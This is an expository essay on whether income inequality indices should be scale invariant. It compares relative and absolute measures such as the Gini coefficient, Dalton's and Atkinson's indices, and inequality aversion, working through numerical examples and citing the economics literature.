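# Scale Invariance in Measures of Income Inequality and the Case Against It

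## What an inequality index does when all incomes grow

An index of income inequality is a formula that turns a list of incomes into a single number, which is larger the more unequal the incomes are. Economists use such indices to compare countries, or one country at different dates. Average income usually differs between the cases too, so anyone who picks an index also decides, often without noticing, whether inequality changes when every income doubles in purchasing power.

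Almost all known indices keep their value when all incomes grow in the same proportion, as Subramanian (2014) notes in *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*, because each person's share of the total stays the same. But the gap between rich and poor, measured in purchasing power, grows in that proportion too, and some economists have argued since the 1970s that a measure of inequality should reflect this. According to *Global Inequality*, a study of incomes across the world from 1975 to 2010, inequality fell substantially on the usual indices and rose considerably on indices that track the absolute gap.

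Two people and three distributions are enough to show the disagreement. Incomes are in dollars a day at constant prices, with the poorer person's listed first. The starting point is A = (10, 30). Doubling both incomes gives B = (20, 60), and adding 10 to each gives C = (20, 40). The poorer person ends up with 20 in both B and C, but in B the richer person receives 30 of the 40 dollars added to A's total.

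### The Gini coefficient and the transfer principle

The mean income, μ, is 20 in A, 40 in B and 30 in C. To show how people share the total income, economists often draw a Lorenz curve, which Max Lorenz introduced in 1905. For each fraction of the population, counting from the poorest up, the curve plots the share of total income that fraction receives. If everyone had the same income, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In A the poorer half of the population receives a quarter of the income, so at the halfway point the curve is at 25 percent, below the diagonal's 50 percent. B has the same curve. In C the poorer half receives a third, and the curve is closer to the diagonal.

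The Gini coefficient, after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, condenses the curve into a number. It is the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. An equivalent formula works directly from the incomes x₁, …, xₙ of n people:

G = (1 / 2n²μ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between each person's income and everyone's, including his own, divided by twice the mean income. In A the four gaps are 0, 20, 20 and 0, so the average is 10, and dividing by 40 gives 0.25. In B the average gap is 20 and twice the mean is 80, which gives 0.25 again. In C the average gap is 10 and twice the mean is 60, so the coefficient falls to 0.167.

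A statistician might instead use the variance, which is the average squared distance of incomes from their mean, or its square root, the standard deviation. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation.

| | A = (10, 30) | B = (20, 60) | C = (20, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
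| Gini coefficient times the mean | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Variance | 100 | 400 | 100 |

All five measures satisfy the transfer principle, the one requirement that nearly everyone in the field accepts. Under this principle, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one lowers inequality, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. If the richer person in A gives the poorer one 5 dollars, the incomes become (15, 25), the Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the variance falls from 100 to 25.

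A transfer, however, doesn't change total income, so no series of transfers leads from A, with a total of 40 dollars, to B, with 80. The transfer principle therefore has no bearing on whether growth has changed inequality, and two indices can both satisfy it and still disagree about how B compares with A. For example, the Gini coefficient and the Gini coefficient times the mean rank distributions with the same mean in the same order, and can disagree only when the means differ.

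### Relative and absolute indices

The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation have the same value in A and B. They are scale invariant, meaning that I(λx) = I(x) for every distribution x and every positive number λ. Economists call such an index relative. The Gini coefficient times the mean, the standard deviation and the variance have the same value in A and C. They are translation invariant, meaning that I(x + δ) = I(x) when everyone's income rises by δ. Such an index is called absolute. Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga (2020) state both conditions in this form in *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement*. They apply scale invariance only to positive incomes and allow absolute comparisons for incomes of any sign.

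The Gini coefficient is half the average income gap between people, divided by mean income. Multiplying it by the mean undoes that division and gives half the average gap in dollars, which economists call the absolute Gini. *Distance-based social index numbers* (Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Weber, 2020) traces both the absolute and relative versions to Gini's 1912 book.

An index that satisfies the transfer principle cannot be both relative and absolute. Halving the incomes in A gives (5, 15), and adding 10 to each then gives (15, 25). An index with both kinds of invariance would give (15, 25) the same value as A. But A also becomes (15, 25) when the richer person gives 5 dollars to the poorer, so by the transfer principle (15, 25) must be less unequal. Some economists give up both invariances and use an intermediate index, which rises from A to B and falls from A to C. The French economist Serge-Christophe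 Kolm, who set out these alternatives in 1976, called relative indices rightist, absolute ones leftist and those in between centrist.

Each invariance condition gives implausible results in some cases, and Subramanian collects several. If incomes grow from (1, 100) to (2, 105), the poorer person's income rises by 100 percent and the richer person's by 5 percent. Relative inequality therefore falls (the Gini coefficient drops from 0.490 to 0.481), although 5 of the 6 new units go to the richer person. If incomes instead grow from (0, 1) to (0, 100), a relative index cannot change, even though the richer person has 100 times as much and the poorer person still has nothing. Subramanian regards this as a basic defect, since an index should surely rise when only the rich gain. The defect disappears if the poorer person has any positive income, because the usual relative indices then rise when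 only the richer person gains. Subramanian replies that the case in which one person has everything is too important to leave out.

Absolute indices have the opposite problem. If each person in (1 million, 2 million) loses 1 million, the result is (0, 1 million). The gap is the same, so an absolute index is the same, but the comparison was between two millionaires and is now between a millionaire and a destitute person. Subramanian also compares (0, 1) with (99, 100). Absolute inequality is equal in the two, though 99 and 100 are nearly the same. He presents this as a conflict between translation invariance and continuity, the requirement that small changes in incomes produce only small changes in the index. That goes too far, because the standard deviation satisfies both. The example does show how strongly most people's sense of a gap's size depends on the incomes on either side of it.

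### A change of unit and a change in real income

Multiplying every income by the same number can represent either a change of unit or real growth. A is (10, 30) in dollars and (1,000, 3,000) in cents, but nobody is richer or poorer when the unit changes. With real growth, as in B, people have more to spend. Nobody thinks that counting in cents makes a society more unequal, so the dispute over scale invariance is about real growth.

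The two events are easy to confuse because a formula uses numbers without their units. The pair (20, 60) could be B in dollars or A in half-dollars. If an index must give the same number whatever the unit, it must therefore give the same number for A and B, which makes scale invariance look like a bookkeeping requirement. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, suspects that this reasoning explains much of the popularity of relative indices.

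An economist can reject scale invariance without letting the choice of currency decide which country is more unequal, and there are two ways to do so. The first is to let the index carry a unit, as a length does. The absolute Gini of A is then 5 dollars, or 500 cents, which are the same amount. The second is to require only unit consistency, which means that a change of unit may alter an index's value but never which of two distributions it ranks as more unequal. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* illustrates this requirement with incomes converted from rupees to dollars. Every scale-invariant index is unit consistent, but some unit-consistent indices, such as the absolute Gini, are not scale invariant. The absolute Gini ranks B above A and A level with C in both dollars and cents, because converting to cents multiplies every value by a hundred.

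Inflation is also a change of unit, but correcting for it takes more work. If money incomes go from (10, 30) to (20, 60) while all prices double, purchasing power is unchanged. Neither the relative nor the absolute Gini should change, but an absolute Gini computed from the uncorrected figures would double. Users of absolute indices therefore have to express all incomes at the prices of one date, a step that users of relative indices can skip if prices have risen equally for everyone. This is a real convenience, but it is not an argument about what inequality is.

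Prices seldom rise equally for everyone. Ruiz-Castillo (1994), in *A Complete Model for Welfare Analysis*, divides each household's money income by its own cost-of-living index and separates two effects. A general rise in money amounts is purely monetary and has no moral significance. But if prices have risen less for the goods poor households buy than for those rich households buy, the real distribution has changed, and even a relative index computed from money incomes will not reflect the change. Doubling everyone's pay therefore counts as equal proportional growth in this dispute only if it doubles what each person can buy.

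### The social welfare function behind the index

Whether society is better off is a separate question from whether inequality has changed. Almost anyone would say that B is better than A, since both people have more. A social welfare function W expresses such judgements by ranking income distributions from worse to better. Economists usually assume that W rises when anyone's income rises and when a richer person gives to a poorer one. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* sets out a common defence of the assumption about transfers, which takes social welfare to be average utility and supposes that an extra dollar adds less to a person's utility the more that person already has.

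Two properties of W correspond to the two kinds of invariance. W is homothetic if multiplying both of two distributions by the same number never changes their ranking:

W(x) ≥ W(y) exactly when W(λx) ≥ W(λy), for every λ > 0.

It is translatable if adding the same amount to every income in both never changes their ranking:

W(x) ≥ W(y) exactly when W(x + δ) ≥ W(y + δ), for every δ that keeps incomes in the permitted range.

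Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, covers both with a single condition. If income distributions x and y are equally good, then T(x) and T(y) must also be equally good, where T is whichever change in incomes is supposed to leave inequality unchanged.

Let W be the product of the two incomes. A scores 300 and the equal distribution (18, 18) scores 324, so W ranks the equal distribution higher. If both incomes double, the order stays the same, with B at 1,200 and (36, 36) at 1,296. If both incomes instead rise by 10, the order reverses, with C at 800 and (28, 28) at 784. This W is homothetic but not translatable. Roughly speaking, a fixed gap of 20 dollars matters less under W as the people on either side of it grow richer.

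To get an index from W, economists use the equally distributed equivalent income, which is the income that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. For A it is the square root of 300, about 17.3. That is 2.7 below the mean of 20, so by the standard of this W, inequality wastes 13.4 percent of A's income. For B the equivalent income is 34.6 and the mean is 40, so the waste is also 13.4 percent. Ruiz-Castillo reports that, in general, this index, as a share of the mean, is scale invariant if and only if W is homothetic. Measured as an amount of income per person, the waste is translation invariant if and only if W is translatable.

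Strictly, a welfare function is homothetic and the inequality index derived from it is scale invariant, though writers sometimes speak loosely of homothetic indices. The distinction matters because doubling all incomes changes welfare (the product goes from 300 to 1,200) and preserves only the ranking of one distribution against another. A relative index also need not come from a homothetic function. Ruiz-Castillo describes a wider class, the weakly homothetic functions, in which welfare depends on the mean and some relative index of inequality, but the trade-off between them is not specified. One can therefore believe that A and B are equally unequal and still hold that a rich society should give up a larger share of its income than a poor one to eliminate inequality.

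Some welfare functions are compatible with both relative and absolute measures of inequality. Let W be three quarters of the poorer person's income plus one quarter of the richer person's. This W is both homothetic and translatable, and its equally distributed equivalent incomes are 15 in A, 30 in B and 25 in C. Their shortfalls from the mean are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.167 as shares of the mean, which is the Gini coefficient, and 5, 10 and 5 as amounts, which is the absolute Gini. Two economists could therefore agree on how good each distribution is and still disagree about whether inequality rose between A and B.

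## 1920 to 1970: how the standard indices came to ignore the level of income

In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), the British economist Hugh Dalton compared unequal incomes to uneven rainfall. A farmer objects to uneven rainfall because part of the potential crop is lost, and Dalton thought the objection to unequal incomes was the loss of potential economic welfare. He called clearly wrong an American writer's view, from early in the twentieth century, that an economist measuring the inequality of wealth has the same statistical problem as a biologist measuring a physical characteristic. Dalton based his measure of inequality on the lost welfare, and it falls when all incomes double.

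### Dalton's measure of lost welfare

Dalton assumed that everyone gets the same welfare f(x) from an income of x, that an extra dollar adds less welfare the more income a person has, and that total welfare is the sum over all people. An equal division of a given total then produces the most welfare. He defined inequality as the welfare attainable under equal division, divided by the welfare people actually attain:

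D = n · f(μ) / Σᵢ f(xᵢ)

As long as total welfare is positive, D is 1 when incomes are equal and more than 1 otherwise. Its value depends on f, and Dalton tried two functions. The first was Bernoulli's hypothesis, f(x) = log x, under which every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Dalton thought this made welfare rise too fast at high incomes. He preferred f(x) = c − 1/x, which levels off at c as income grows and is zero at an income of 1/c.

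Suppose that welfare is zero at 5 dollars a day, so that c = 0.2. In A = (10, 30) the two people have welfare of 0.1 and 0.167, an average of 0.133. With the mean income of 20, each would have 0.15, so D is 0.15 / 0.133 = 1.125. In B = (20, 60) the average is 0.167, equal division would give each person 0.175, and D is 1.05. Doubling both incomes halves the welfare lost to inequality per person, from 0.0167 to 0.0083, and raises the welfare attained. With the logarithm, doubling incomes leaves the loss unchanged but still raises the welfare attained, so D also falls.

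Dalton generalised this into a "principle of proportionate additions to incomes", under which raising all incomes by the same proportion reduces inequality and lowering them by the same proportion increases it. He contrasted this with a suggestion in a textbook by Frank Taussig that such changes leave inequality unaffected. He wrote in a footnote that the additions had to be genuine, since counting incomes in shillings instead of pounds would not make Britain more equal. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, report that Dalton believed proportionate additions increase inequality, but he wrote the opposite.

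On Dalton's account, equal additions to incomes reduce inequality more than proportional additions do. Dividing 20 more dollars between the two people in A in proportion to their incomes gives (15, 45), for which D is 1.071. Giving each person 10 dollars instead gives C = (20, 40), for which D is 1.026. Both distributions have the same total, and C differs from (15, 45) only by a transfer of 5 dollars from the richer person to the poorer.

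Dalton then tested seven measures that statisticians already used. Three were absolute, including the standard deviation and the average gap between incomes. These rise when all incomes grow in proportion, and he dropped them. The other four were relative, including the coefficient of variation and the average gap divided by the mean, which is twice the Gini coefficient. These don't change under proportionate growth, so they failed his test too. But they came closer to passing than the absolute measures, and he kept them. Dalton thus saw scale invariance as a defect, which he tolerated in the best measures available. He even called the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean "inferior" to the ratio of their logarithms, because proportionate additions to incomes don't change the first ratio. Where statistics were nearly perfect, he proposed using the ratio of logarithms to check the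 other measures, since it alone fell when incomes grew.

### The constant in Dalton's index

Dalton proved his principle only for two welfare functions, the logarithm of income x and c − 1/x, and provisionally accepted it as true in general. It fails when welfare is the square root of income, because doubling all incomes then multiplies everyone's welfare by about 1.41 and leaves D unchanged. If a constant is added to the square root, doubling all incomes can raise or lower D.

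| Welfare from an income of x | D in A | D in B | Effect of doubling incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x − 3 | 1.115 | 1.069 | Falls |
| √x | 1.035 | 1.035 | None |
| √x + 10 | 1.011 | 1.013 | Rises |

A constant in the welfare function adds the same amount to the numerator and denominator of D, which moves the ratio closer to 1 if the constant is positive and further from 1 if it is negative. When incomes double, the part of welfare that depends on income grows but the constant does not, so the constant has less effect and D moves back towards the value it would have without it.

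Yet for a fixed number of people, the three functions in the table rank all income distributions identically, because adding 10 to everyone's welfare adds the same amount to every total. Two economists could agree about every redistribution and still disagree about whether growth from A to B raised inequality, only because they disagree about the income at which welfare is zero. Schwartz and Winship point out that Dalton's index requires a ratio scale for welfare, meaning one with a true zero, like length but unlike temperature in Celsius. Dalton accepted this requirement, remarking that his preferred index involves an estimate of the minimum income that yields positive welfare, and that such estimates are not easy to make.

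### Atkinson's index

Fifty years later another British economist, Anthony Atkinson, removed the constant in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970) by measuring the loss from inequality as an amount of income instead of welfare. Atkinson cites Kolm's *The optimal production of social justice* (1969). In a memorial article, Aaberge et al. (2017) credit Atkinson's paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and note that Kolm had advanced similar ideas independently.

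Atkinson's index rests on the equally distributed equivalent income, here written y_e:

W(y_e, …, y_e) = W(x₁, …, xₙ)

The index of inequality is the proportion by which y_e falls short of the mean:

I = 1 − y_e / μ

With Dalton's preferred function, y_e solves c − 1/y_e = c − (average of 1/xᵢ). The constant c cancels, whatever its value. In A the average of 1/10 and 1/30 is 1/15, so y_e is 15 and I is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. In B the average of 1/20 and 1/60 is 1/30, so y_e is 30 and I is 1 − 30/40, again 0.25. (That this equals the Gini coefficient of A and B is a coincidence. In C the index is 0.111 and the Gini coefficient 0.167.)

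*Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* describes the index as measuring how much society would be willing to give up to eliminate inequality. An index of 0.25 means that society could give up a quarter of its income and be no worse off, provided it shared the rest equally.

Dalton's index and Atkinson's can therefore use the same welfare function and still respond differently to growth. From A to B, Dalton's falls from 1.125 to 1.05 and Atkinson's stays at 0.25. Welfare in B is less sensitive to income, so the same relative gap reduces welfare less there, but equal incomes would still provide the same welfare with a quarter less total income.

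Dalton took f to be the welfare a person gets from income, but Atkinson's approach also allows a different reading. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, treats W as the evaluation of an independent judge, who need not be adding up anyone's happiness. Amartya Sen credited Atkinson's article with reviving a basically utilitarian perspective on inequality, but LIS (2017), an income research data centre, comments that nothing in the formulation is inherently utilitarian. On Creedy's reading, evidence about how much happiness money brings cannot by itself settle which f is right, and the judge has to defend the choice of f as a value judgement.

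### The index is scale invariant exactly when welfare is homothetic

Whether I is scale invariant depends on W. To prove the exact condition, we assume that W is continuous and rises when everyone's income rises, so each distribution has one y_e and W ranks distributions by their y_e.

Suppose W is homothetic. The distribution x is exactly as good as the one in which everyone has y_e(x), and multiplying both by λ leaves them equally good. So λx is as good as everyone having λ · y_e(x), which means y_e(λx) = λ · y_e(x). The mean is also multiplied by λ, so the ratio of y_e to the mean is unchanged and I(λx) = I(x).

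Suppose instead that I is scale invariant. Multiplying all incomes by λ then multiplies μ by λ and leaves 1 − I unchanged. Since y_e = μ(1 − I), y_e(λx) = λ · y_e(x) for every x. If x is at least as good as z, then y_e(x) ≥ y_e(z). Multiplying both sides by λ gives y_e(λx) ≥ y_e(λz), so λx is at least as good as λz. W is therefore homothetic.

The theorem turns a question about an index into one about social welfare, but does not answer it. Someone who doubts that A and B are equally unequal will also doubt that W should be homothetic, and cannot reasonably take either property as independent evidence for the other.

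### Why an additive homothetic function sums powers or logarithms

Atkinson also assumed that W is additive, W = Σ f(xᵢ), so that the value of a dollar to one person does not depend on what others have. Very few functions f satisfy both this assumption and homotheticity. The derivation in Fine's *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability* (2019) requires only two people, with incomes x and y, and a twice-differentiable f.

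The social marginal value of income, f′(x), is the gain in welfare from one more unit for a person who has x. The ratio f′(x)/f′(y) is the rate at which society would trade income between the two people. If W is homothetic, this rate stays the same when both incomes are multiplied by t:

f′(x) / f′(y) = f′(tx) / f′(ty)

Cross-multiplying gives f′(x) · f′(ty) = f′(y) · f′(tx). Differentiating both sides with respect to t, and then setting t = 1, gives

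y · f′(x) · f″(y) = x · f′(y) · f″(x)

Dividing both sides by f′(x) · f′(y) puts everything about x on one side and everything about y on the other:

x · f″(x) / f′(x) = y · f″(y) / f′(y)

The two incomes can vary independently, so the equation can hold for all x and y only if both sides equal a constant. Call it −ε. Then x · f″(x) + ε · f′(x) = 0. Multiplying by x^(ε−1) turns the left side into the derivative of x^ε · f′(x). Because that derivative is zero, x^ε · f′(x) must itself be a constant, a, and therefore f′(x) = a · x^(−ε). Integrating once more gives

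f(x) = a · x^(1−ε) / (1 − ε) + b, when ε is not 1

f(x) = a · log x + b, when ε = 1

More income is better, so a is positive, and the transfer principle requires ε to be positive. Neither a nor b affects y_e, which leaves ε as the only choice:

y_e = [ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε))

This becomes the geometric mean when ε = 1 and the harmonic mean when ε = 2. Dalton's preferred function is the case ε = 2, and the ratio of means that he called inferior gives the same ranking of distributions as Atkinson's index with ε = 1. Fine restricts his exponent, 1 − ε, to between 0 and 1, which excludes Dalton's function, although the transfer principle allows any positive ε.

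Without additivity, scale invariance does not restrict the choice to powers and logarithms. The Gini coefficient, for example, is scale invariant but comes from a homothetic function that weights incomes by rank.

### Relative inequality aversion

The relative inequality aversion, ε, equals −x · f″(x)/f′(x), the percentage by which the social marginal value of income falls when income rises by one percent. With ε = 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the income, and a ninth as much to someone with three times as much.

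The formula comes from the theory of risk that Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed in the mid-1960s. For a person with an even chance of receiving 10 or 30 dollars, the certainty equivalent is the sure amount she would accept in place of the gamble. If u is her utility from money, her relative risk aversion at income x is −x · u″(x)/u′(x). If this is 2 at every income, the certainty equivalent is 15 dollars. A person with constant relative risk aversion gives up the same percentage of the average payoff to avoid a gamble whether the stakes are 10 and 30 or 20 and 60. When the two payoffs are instead the incomes of two people, the certainty equivalent becomes the equally distributed equivalent income. Creedy traces Atkinson's one-parameter welfare function to this literature.

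The analogy supplies the mathematics but no reason to keep ε constant. Researchers can try to observe whether people become more or less averse to proportional risks as they grow richer, but they cannot observe how averse a society should be to inequality.

To help readers choose a value, Atkinson proposed imagining a leaky bucket. A judge takes a dollar from the richer person and carries it to the poorer one, and some of it leaks away. How little can arrive before the judge would rather have left the dollar where it was? For a small transfer the answer is the poorer person's income divided by the richer's, raised to the power ε. In Creedy's examples the richer person has twice as much as the poorer, and the judge would accept a loss of 50 cents with an aversion of 1 but only 13 cents with an aversion of 0.2. The richer person in A has three times as much as the poorer, which gives these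 figures:

| Aversion ε | Cents that must arrive, in A or B | y_e in A | Index in A and B | Index in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 18.7 | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 33 | 17.3 | 0.134 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 11 | 15.0 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 0.407 | 0.219 |

As ε grows, y_e approaches the income of the poorest person. At every value of ε, A and B have the same index, because the judge tolerates the same leak in both. A higher ε therefore represents a stronger dislike of inequality, but no value of ε can represent the view that a threefold gap matters more, or less, in a richer society.

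An additive welfare function can express such a view only if aversion changes with income. If f(x) = log(x + 10), relative aversion is x/(x + 10), which rises from 0.5 at an income of 10 to 0.75 at an income of 30, and the index rises from 0.086 in A to 0.104 in B. If f(x) = log(x − 5), for incomes above 5, aversion falls from 2 to 1.2 over the same range and the index falls from 0.191 to 0.157. Both functions satisfy the transfer principle and give a well-defined y_e, and only the assumption of constant aversion excludes them.

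### The reasons for scale invariance

Ebert observes that economists usually distinguish between the size of income and its distribution. If inequality concerns only distribution, an index that also depended on size would confuse growth with redistribution. Atkinson's index, I, fits this distinction well because, as Creedy points out, welfare can be written as μ(1 − I), where μ is mean income and I measures the inequality of its distribution. A rise in I from 0.25 to 0.30 therefore cancels the benefit of a rise in mean income of about 7 percent.

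But an absolute index separates size from distribution just as well. We can write y_e as μ − L, where L is the income per person lost to inequality. If W is translatable, L depends only on the gaps between incomes, not on the mean. "Distribution" can mean either shares or gaps, and wanting to separate it from size is no reason to prefer one meaning over the other.

The measure also has to count all the resources that matter. Schwartz and Winship note that proportional growth of income can increase overall inequality if people share their other resources more equally. Suppose that each person in A also receives public services worth 20 dollars. Their total resources are then (30, 50), with a Gini coefficient of 0.125. If money incomes double and the services stay the same, total resources become (40, 80) and the coefficient rises to 0.167. Someone who accepts scale invariance can therefore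 still conclude that doubling all money incomes made people less equal.

Economists had a practical reason to use indices that ignore the level of income, because they wanted to compare countries and dates. Dalton had already noted that if proportionate additions to incomes don't affect a measure, it can compare distributions whose money units differ in purchasing power. Economists also often lacked the data to use any other kind of measure. The figures that Schwartz and Winship take from the economist Simon Kuznets, for twelve countries around 1950, give only the percentage of total income that each group of the population received. These percentages are enough to compute an approximate Gini coefficient, but an absolute index would also need mean incomes at comparable prices. The lack of data has no bearing on whether A and B are equally unequal, and neither does the argument from units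 of money, which can be addressed by unit consistency.

The Lorenz curve has probably done more than any explicit argument to make scale invariance look natural. According to Creedy, Atkinson showed that when two Lorenz curves do not cross, his index ranks the distributions in the same order at every level of inequality aversion. This is valuable because people with very different values can then agree on the ranking. But Lorenz curves plot shares, so A and B have the same curve, and comparing the curves treats them as equally unequal without any argument that they are. Dalton recommended the curve "provided that our interest is confined to proportions, rather than absolute amounts". As Schwartz and Winship explain, the Lorenz criterion amounts to the transfer principle alone for distributions with the same mean and the same number of people. Scale invariance enters only when means differ.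 A curve can equally well show how many dollars per head the poorest half lacks compared with an equal division, which is 5 dollars in A, 10 in B and 5 in C.

Users also like an index that runs from 0 to 1, as Atkinson's does. These bounds come from dividing by the mean. With positive incomes, y_e lies between the lowest income and the mean, so 1 − y_e/μ lies between 0 and 1 for any W that satisfies the transfer principle. The functions log(x + 10) and log(x − 5) produced indices within these bounds, though neither index was scale invariant.

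Having a single parameter is a more substantial advantage, because an economist can publish the index for three or four values of ε and let readers pick the one that matches their own judgement. In the Kuznets data, 50 of the 66 pairs of countries have Lorenz curves that cross, so their order can depend on the choice of index, including the value of ε. With ε at 0.5, the index that Schwartz and Winship report is 0.188 for India and 0.156 for Sweden. With ε at 2, it is 0.397 for India and 0.540 for Sweden. The higher value gives more weight to the bottom of the distribution, which makes Sweden the more unequal country because its poorest fifth received 3.2 percent of income, against 7.8 percent in India.

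Yet the index is relative at every value of ε. India was far poorer than Sweden in 1950, but multiplying every Indian income by ten would not change any of India's figures. An absolute index can also have a single parameter, as Kolm's 1976 index does.

These reasons explain why relative indices became standard, but most of them concern convenience, and the appeal to shares assumes much of what it is meant to support. Schwartz and Winship accepted the axiom only tentatively, because research had not settled whether it was acceptable. Later writers have mostly been less hesitant. Subramanian reports that economists widely see it as innocuous, despite the challenges to it, and Fine lists it among the common conditions for an index. It also appears among the conditions in the literature on indices that split inequality into parts within and between groups, which Anthony Shorrocks developed in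 1980. Fine nevertheless offers reasons for letting the level of income matter, though they point in opposite directions. Inequality might become relatively more important once people have met their basic needs, or greater equality might be most urgent while income is scarce.

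## From 1973: is the same relative gap worse in a poor society or a rich one?

Someone who wants judgements of inequality to depend on the level of income has to decide whether the same relative gap is worse in a poor society or a rich one. The poorer person in A = (10, 30) may go short of food, while the poorer person in B = (20, 60) may not, which seems to make the gap in A worse. But B is richer and could more easily reduce its gap, so failing to do so is harder to excuse.

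Amartya Sen published *On Economic Inequality* in 1973. A 1997 edition added an annexe on later work, written with James Foster. In a review, Vallentyne (1999) praised the book's verbal discussion of how plausible and significant the various conditions and measures are. In *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment* (August 1973), Sen criticised the variance as a measure of relative inequality because it depends on mean income. For example, the distribution (40, 80) is relatively more equal than A, with a Gini coefficient of 0.167 rather than 0.25, but it has a higher variance, 400 rather than 100. Sen noted that the coefficient of variation avoids this problem.

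As Sen worded it, the objection applies only if the aim is to measure relative inequality, and it gives no reason to prefer relative inequality to some other kind. Economists nevertheless came to treat dependence on the mean as a defect whatever the aim. Subramanian (2004), in *Indicators of Inequality and Poverty*, dropped the variance from serious consideration because it is not scale invariant, ten years before he collected cases against scale invariance.

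A gap can also do more harm without being larger. According to Subramanian, Sen insisted in 1978 that an index of inequality must measure inequality itself, not the welfare lost to it. A temperature of 39 degrees may be more dangerous for a newborn than for an adult, but a thermometer should show 39 for both. Someone who accepts Sen's point can believe that inequality does more harm in poor countries and still measure it with the Gini coefficient. Users of Atkinson's index can't separate the amount of inequality from its harm, because the index is defined as the share of income lost to inequality. If that share depends on how rich a society is, the index does too.

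### Inequality aversion that changes with income

Atkinson's index is the share of its income that a society could give up in return for equality, so it is a kind of budget share spent on equality. Economists call a good a necessity if people spend a smaller share of their budget on it as they grow richer, and a luxury if they spend a larger share. Fine applies these terms to the two views of inequality, calling equality a necessity if the index falls when all incomes grow in proportion, and a luxury if it rises.

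When welfare is additive, W = Σ f(xᵢ), the effect of proportional growth on the index depends on how relative inequality aversion, ε(x), changes with income. Growth raises the index for every unequal distribution if aversion rises with income, and lowers it if aversion falls.

To prove this, suppose that all incomes grow by a factor λ greater than 1. Define g(x) = f(λx), and let z be the equally distributed equivalent income of the old distribution under g. Then f(λz) equals the average of f(λxᵢ), so λz is the equivalent income after growth under f. The index after growth is 1 − (λz)/(λμ), or 1 − z/μ. Growth therefore has the same effect on the index as keeping incomes fixed and replacing f with g.

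At income x, g has the same aversion that f has at λx. If aversion rises with income, g is therefore more averse than f at every income. This means g′(x)/f′(x) falls as x rises, so g is a concave function h of f. The average of a concave function is below the function of the average, so the average of g(xᵢ) is below h(f(y_e)), which is g(y_e). Hence z is below y_e and the index has risen. If aversion falls with income, the inequalities reverse and the index has fallen.

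John Pratt proved the same result about gambles. A gamble's risk premium is its average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. A person who is more risk averse at every level of wealth has a larger premium for every gamble, so if relative risk aversion rises with wealth, doubling all payoffs makes the premium a larger share of the average payoff.

For small gaps, the Arrow–Pratt approximation to the risk premium gives a simple formula:

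I ≈ ½ · ε(μ) · (coefficient of variation)²

Proportional growth leaves the coefficient of variation alone, so it can change the index only by changing aversion at the mean. The coefficient is 0.5 in both A and B, and the formula reduces to ε(μ)/8. The gap in A and B is not small, but the approximation is still close for three of the welfare functions used earlier:

| Welfare from an income of x | Aversion at 20 and at 40 | Approximate index in A and B | Exact index in A and B |
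|---|---|---|---|
| log x | 1 and 1 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.134 and 0.134 |
| log(x + 10) | 0.67 and 0.80 | 0.083 and 0.100 | 0.086 and 0.104 |
| log(x − 5) | 1.33 and 1.14 | 0.167 and 0.143 | 0.191 and 0.157 |

Equality is a luxury under log(x + 10) and a necessity under log(x − 5). It is more strongly a luxury under the exponential function behind Kolm's absolute index, because relative inequality aversion then rises in direct proportion to income.

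### The case that inequality is worse in a poor society

Guillaume Allègre argues in *Are our inequality indicators biased?* that a richer society is in practice more egalitarian than a poorer one with the same Gini coefficient. He compares two people in France with incomes of 500 and 1,000 euros, then multiplies both incomes by ten. At the original incomes, one person lives in dire poverty and the other is at the poverty line. At 5,000 and 10,000 euros, they live much alike, except that the richer one probably has a somewhat larger and better located home and goes to more luxurious restaurants. The income gap is ten times as large and the ratio is the same, but Allègre thinks inequality may have fallen.

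The example is persuasive about living conditions but less clearly relevant to growth. Both pairs live in today's France, where someone on 5,000 euros is comfortable partly because most people have less. If everyone's income had risen tenfold, the person on 5,000 euros would be competing for housing with people who had also become ten times richer. Allègre himself remarks that high rents increase inequality where the supply of housing is constrained. The comparison works better for food and heating, since how much of them a person needs depends little on what others earn.

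He also appeals to research on risk, which he says shows that people would give up more than 10 percent of a high income to avoid losing 10 percent of a low one. This requires relative risk aversion to be above 1, but doesn't require it to fall with income. Suppose that aversion is 2 at every income. A person with 10 dollars who loses 1 then suffers as much as a person with 30 dollars who loses 7.5, which is 25 percent. Yet with this constant aversion, Atkinson's index is 0.25 in both A and B. Allègre also notes that if taxes are to demand an equal sacrifice from everyone, the better off should pay a higher percentage, but that too follows from constant aversion above 1.

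The evidence on risk does support a claim about welfare. With aversion of 2, doubling all incomes halves the welfare lost to inequality, as it did in Dalton's calculation, because each dollar then matters less. One could go further and measure the inequality of welfare itself. Sattinger (2019) mentions that Sen suggested in 1992 replacing incomes with utilities in Atkinson's index. The same substitution can make a large difference to the Gini coefficient. With Dalton's function 0.2 − 1/x, the two people in A have welfare of 0.1 and 0.167, and those in B have 0.15 and 0.183. The Gini coefficient of welfare is 0.125 in A and 0.05 in B, although that of income is 0.25 in both.

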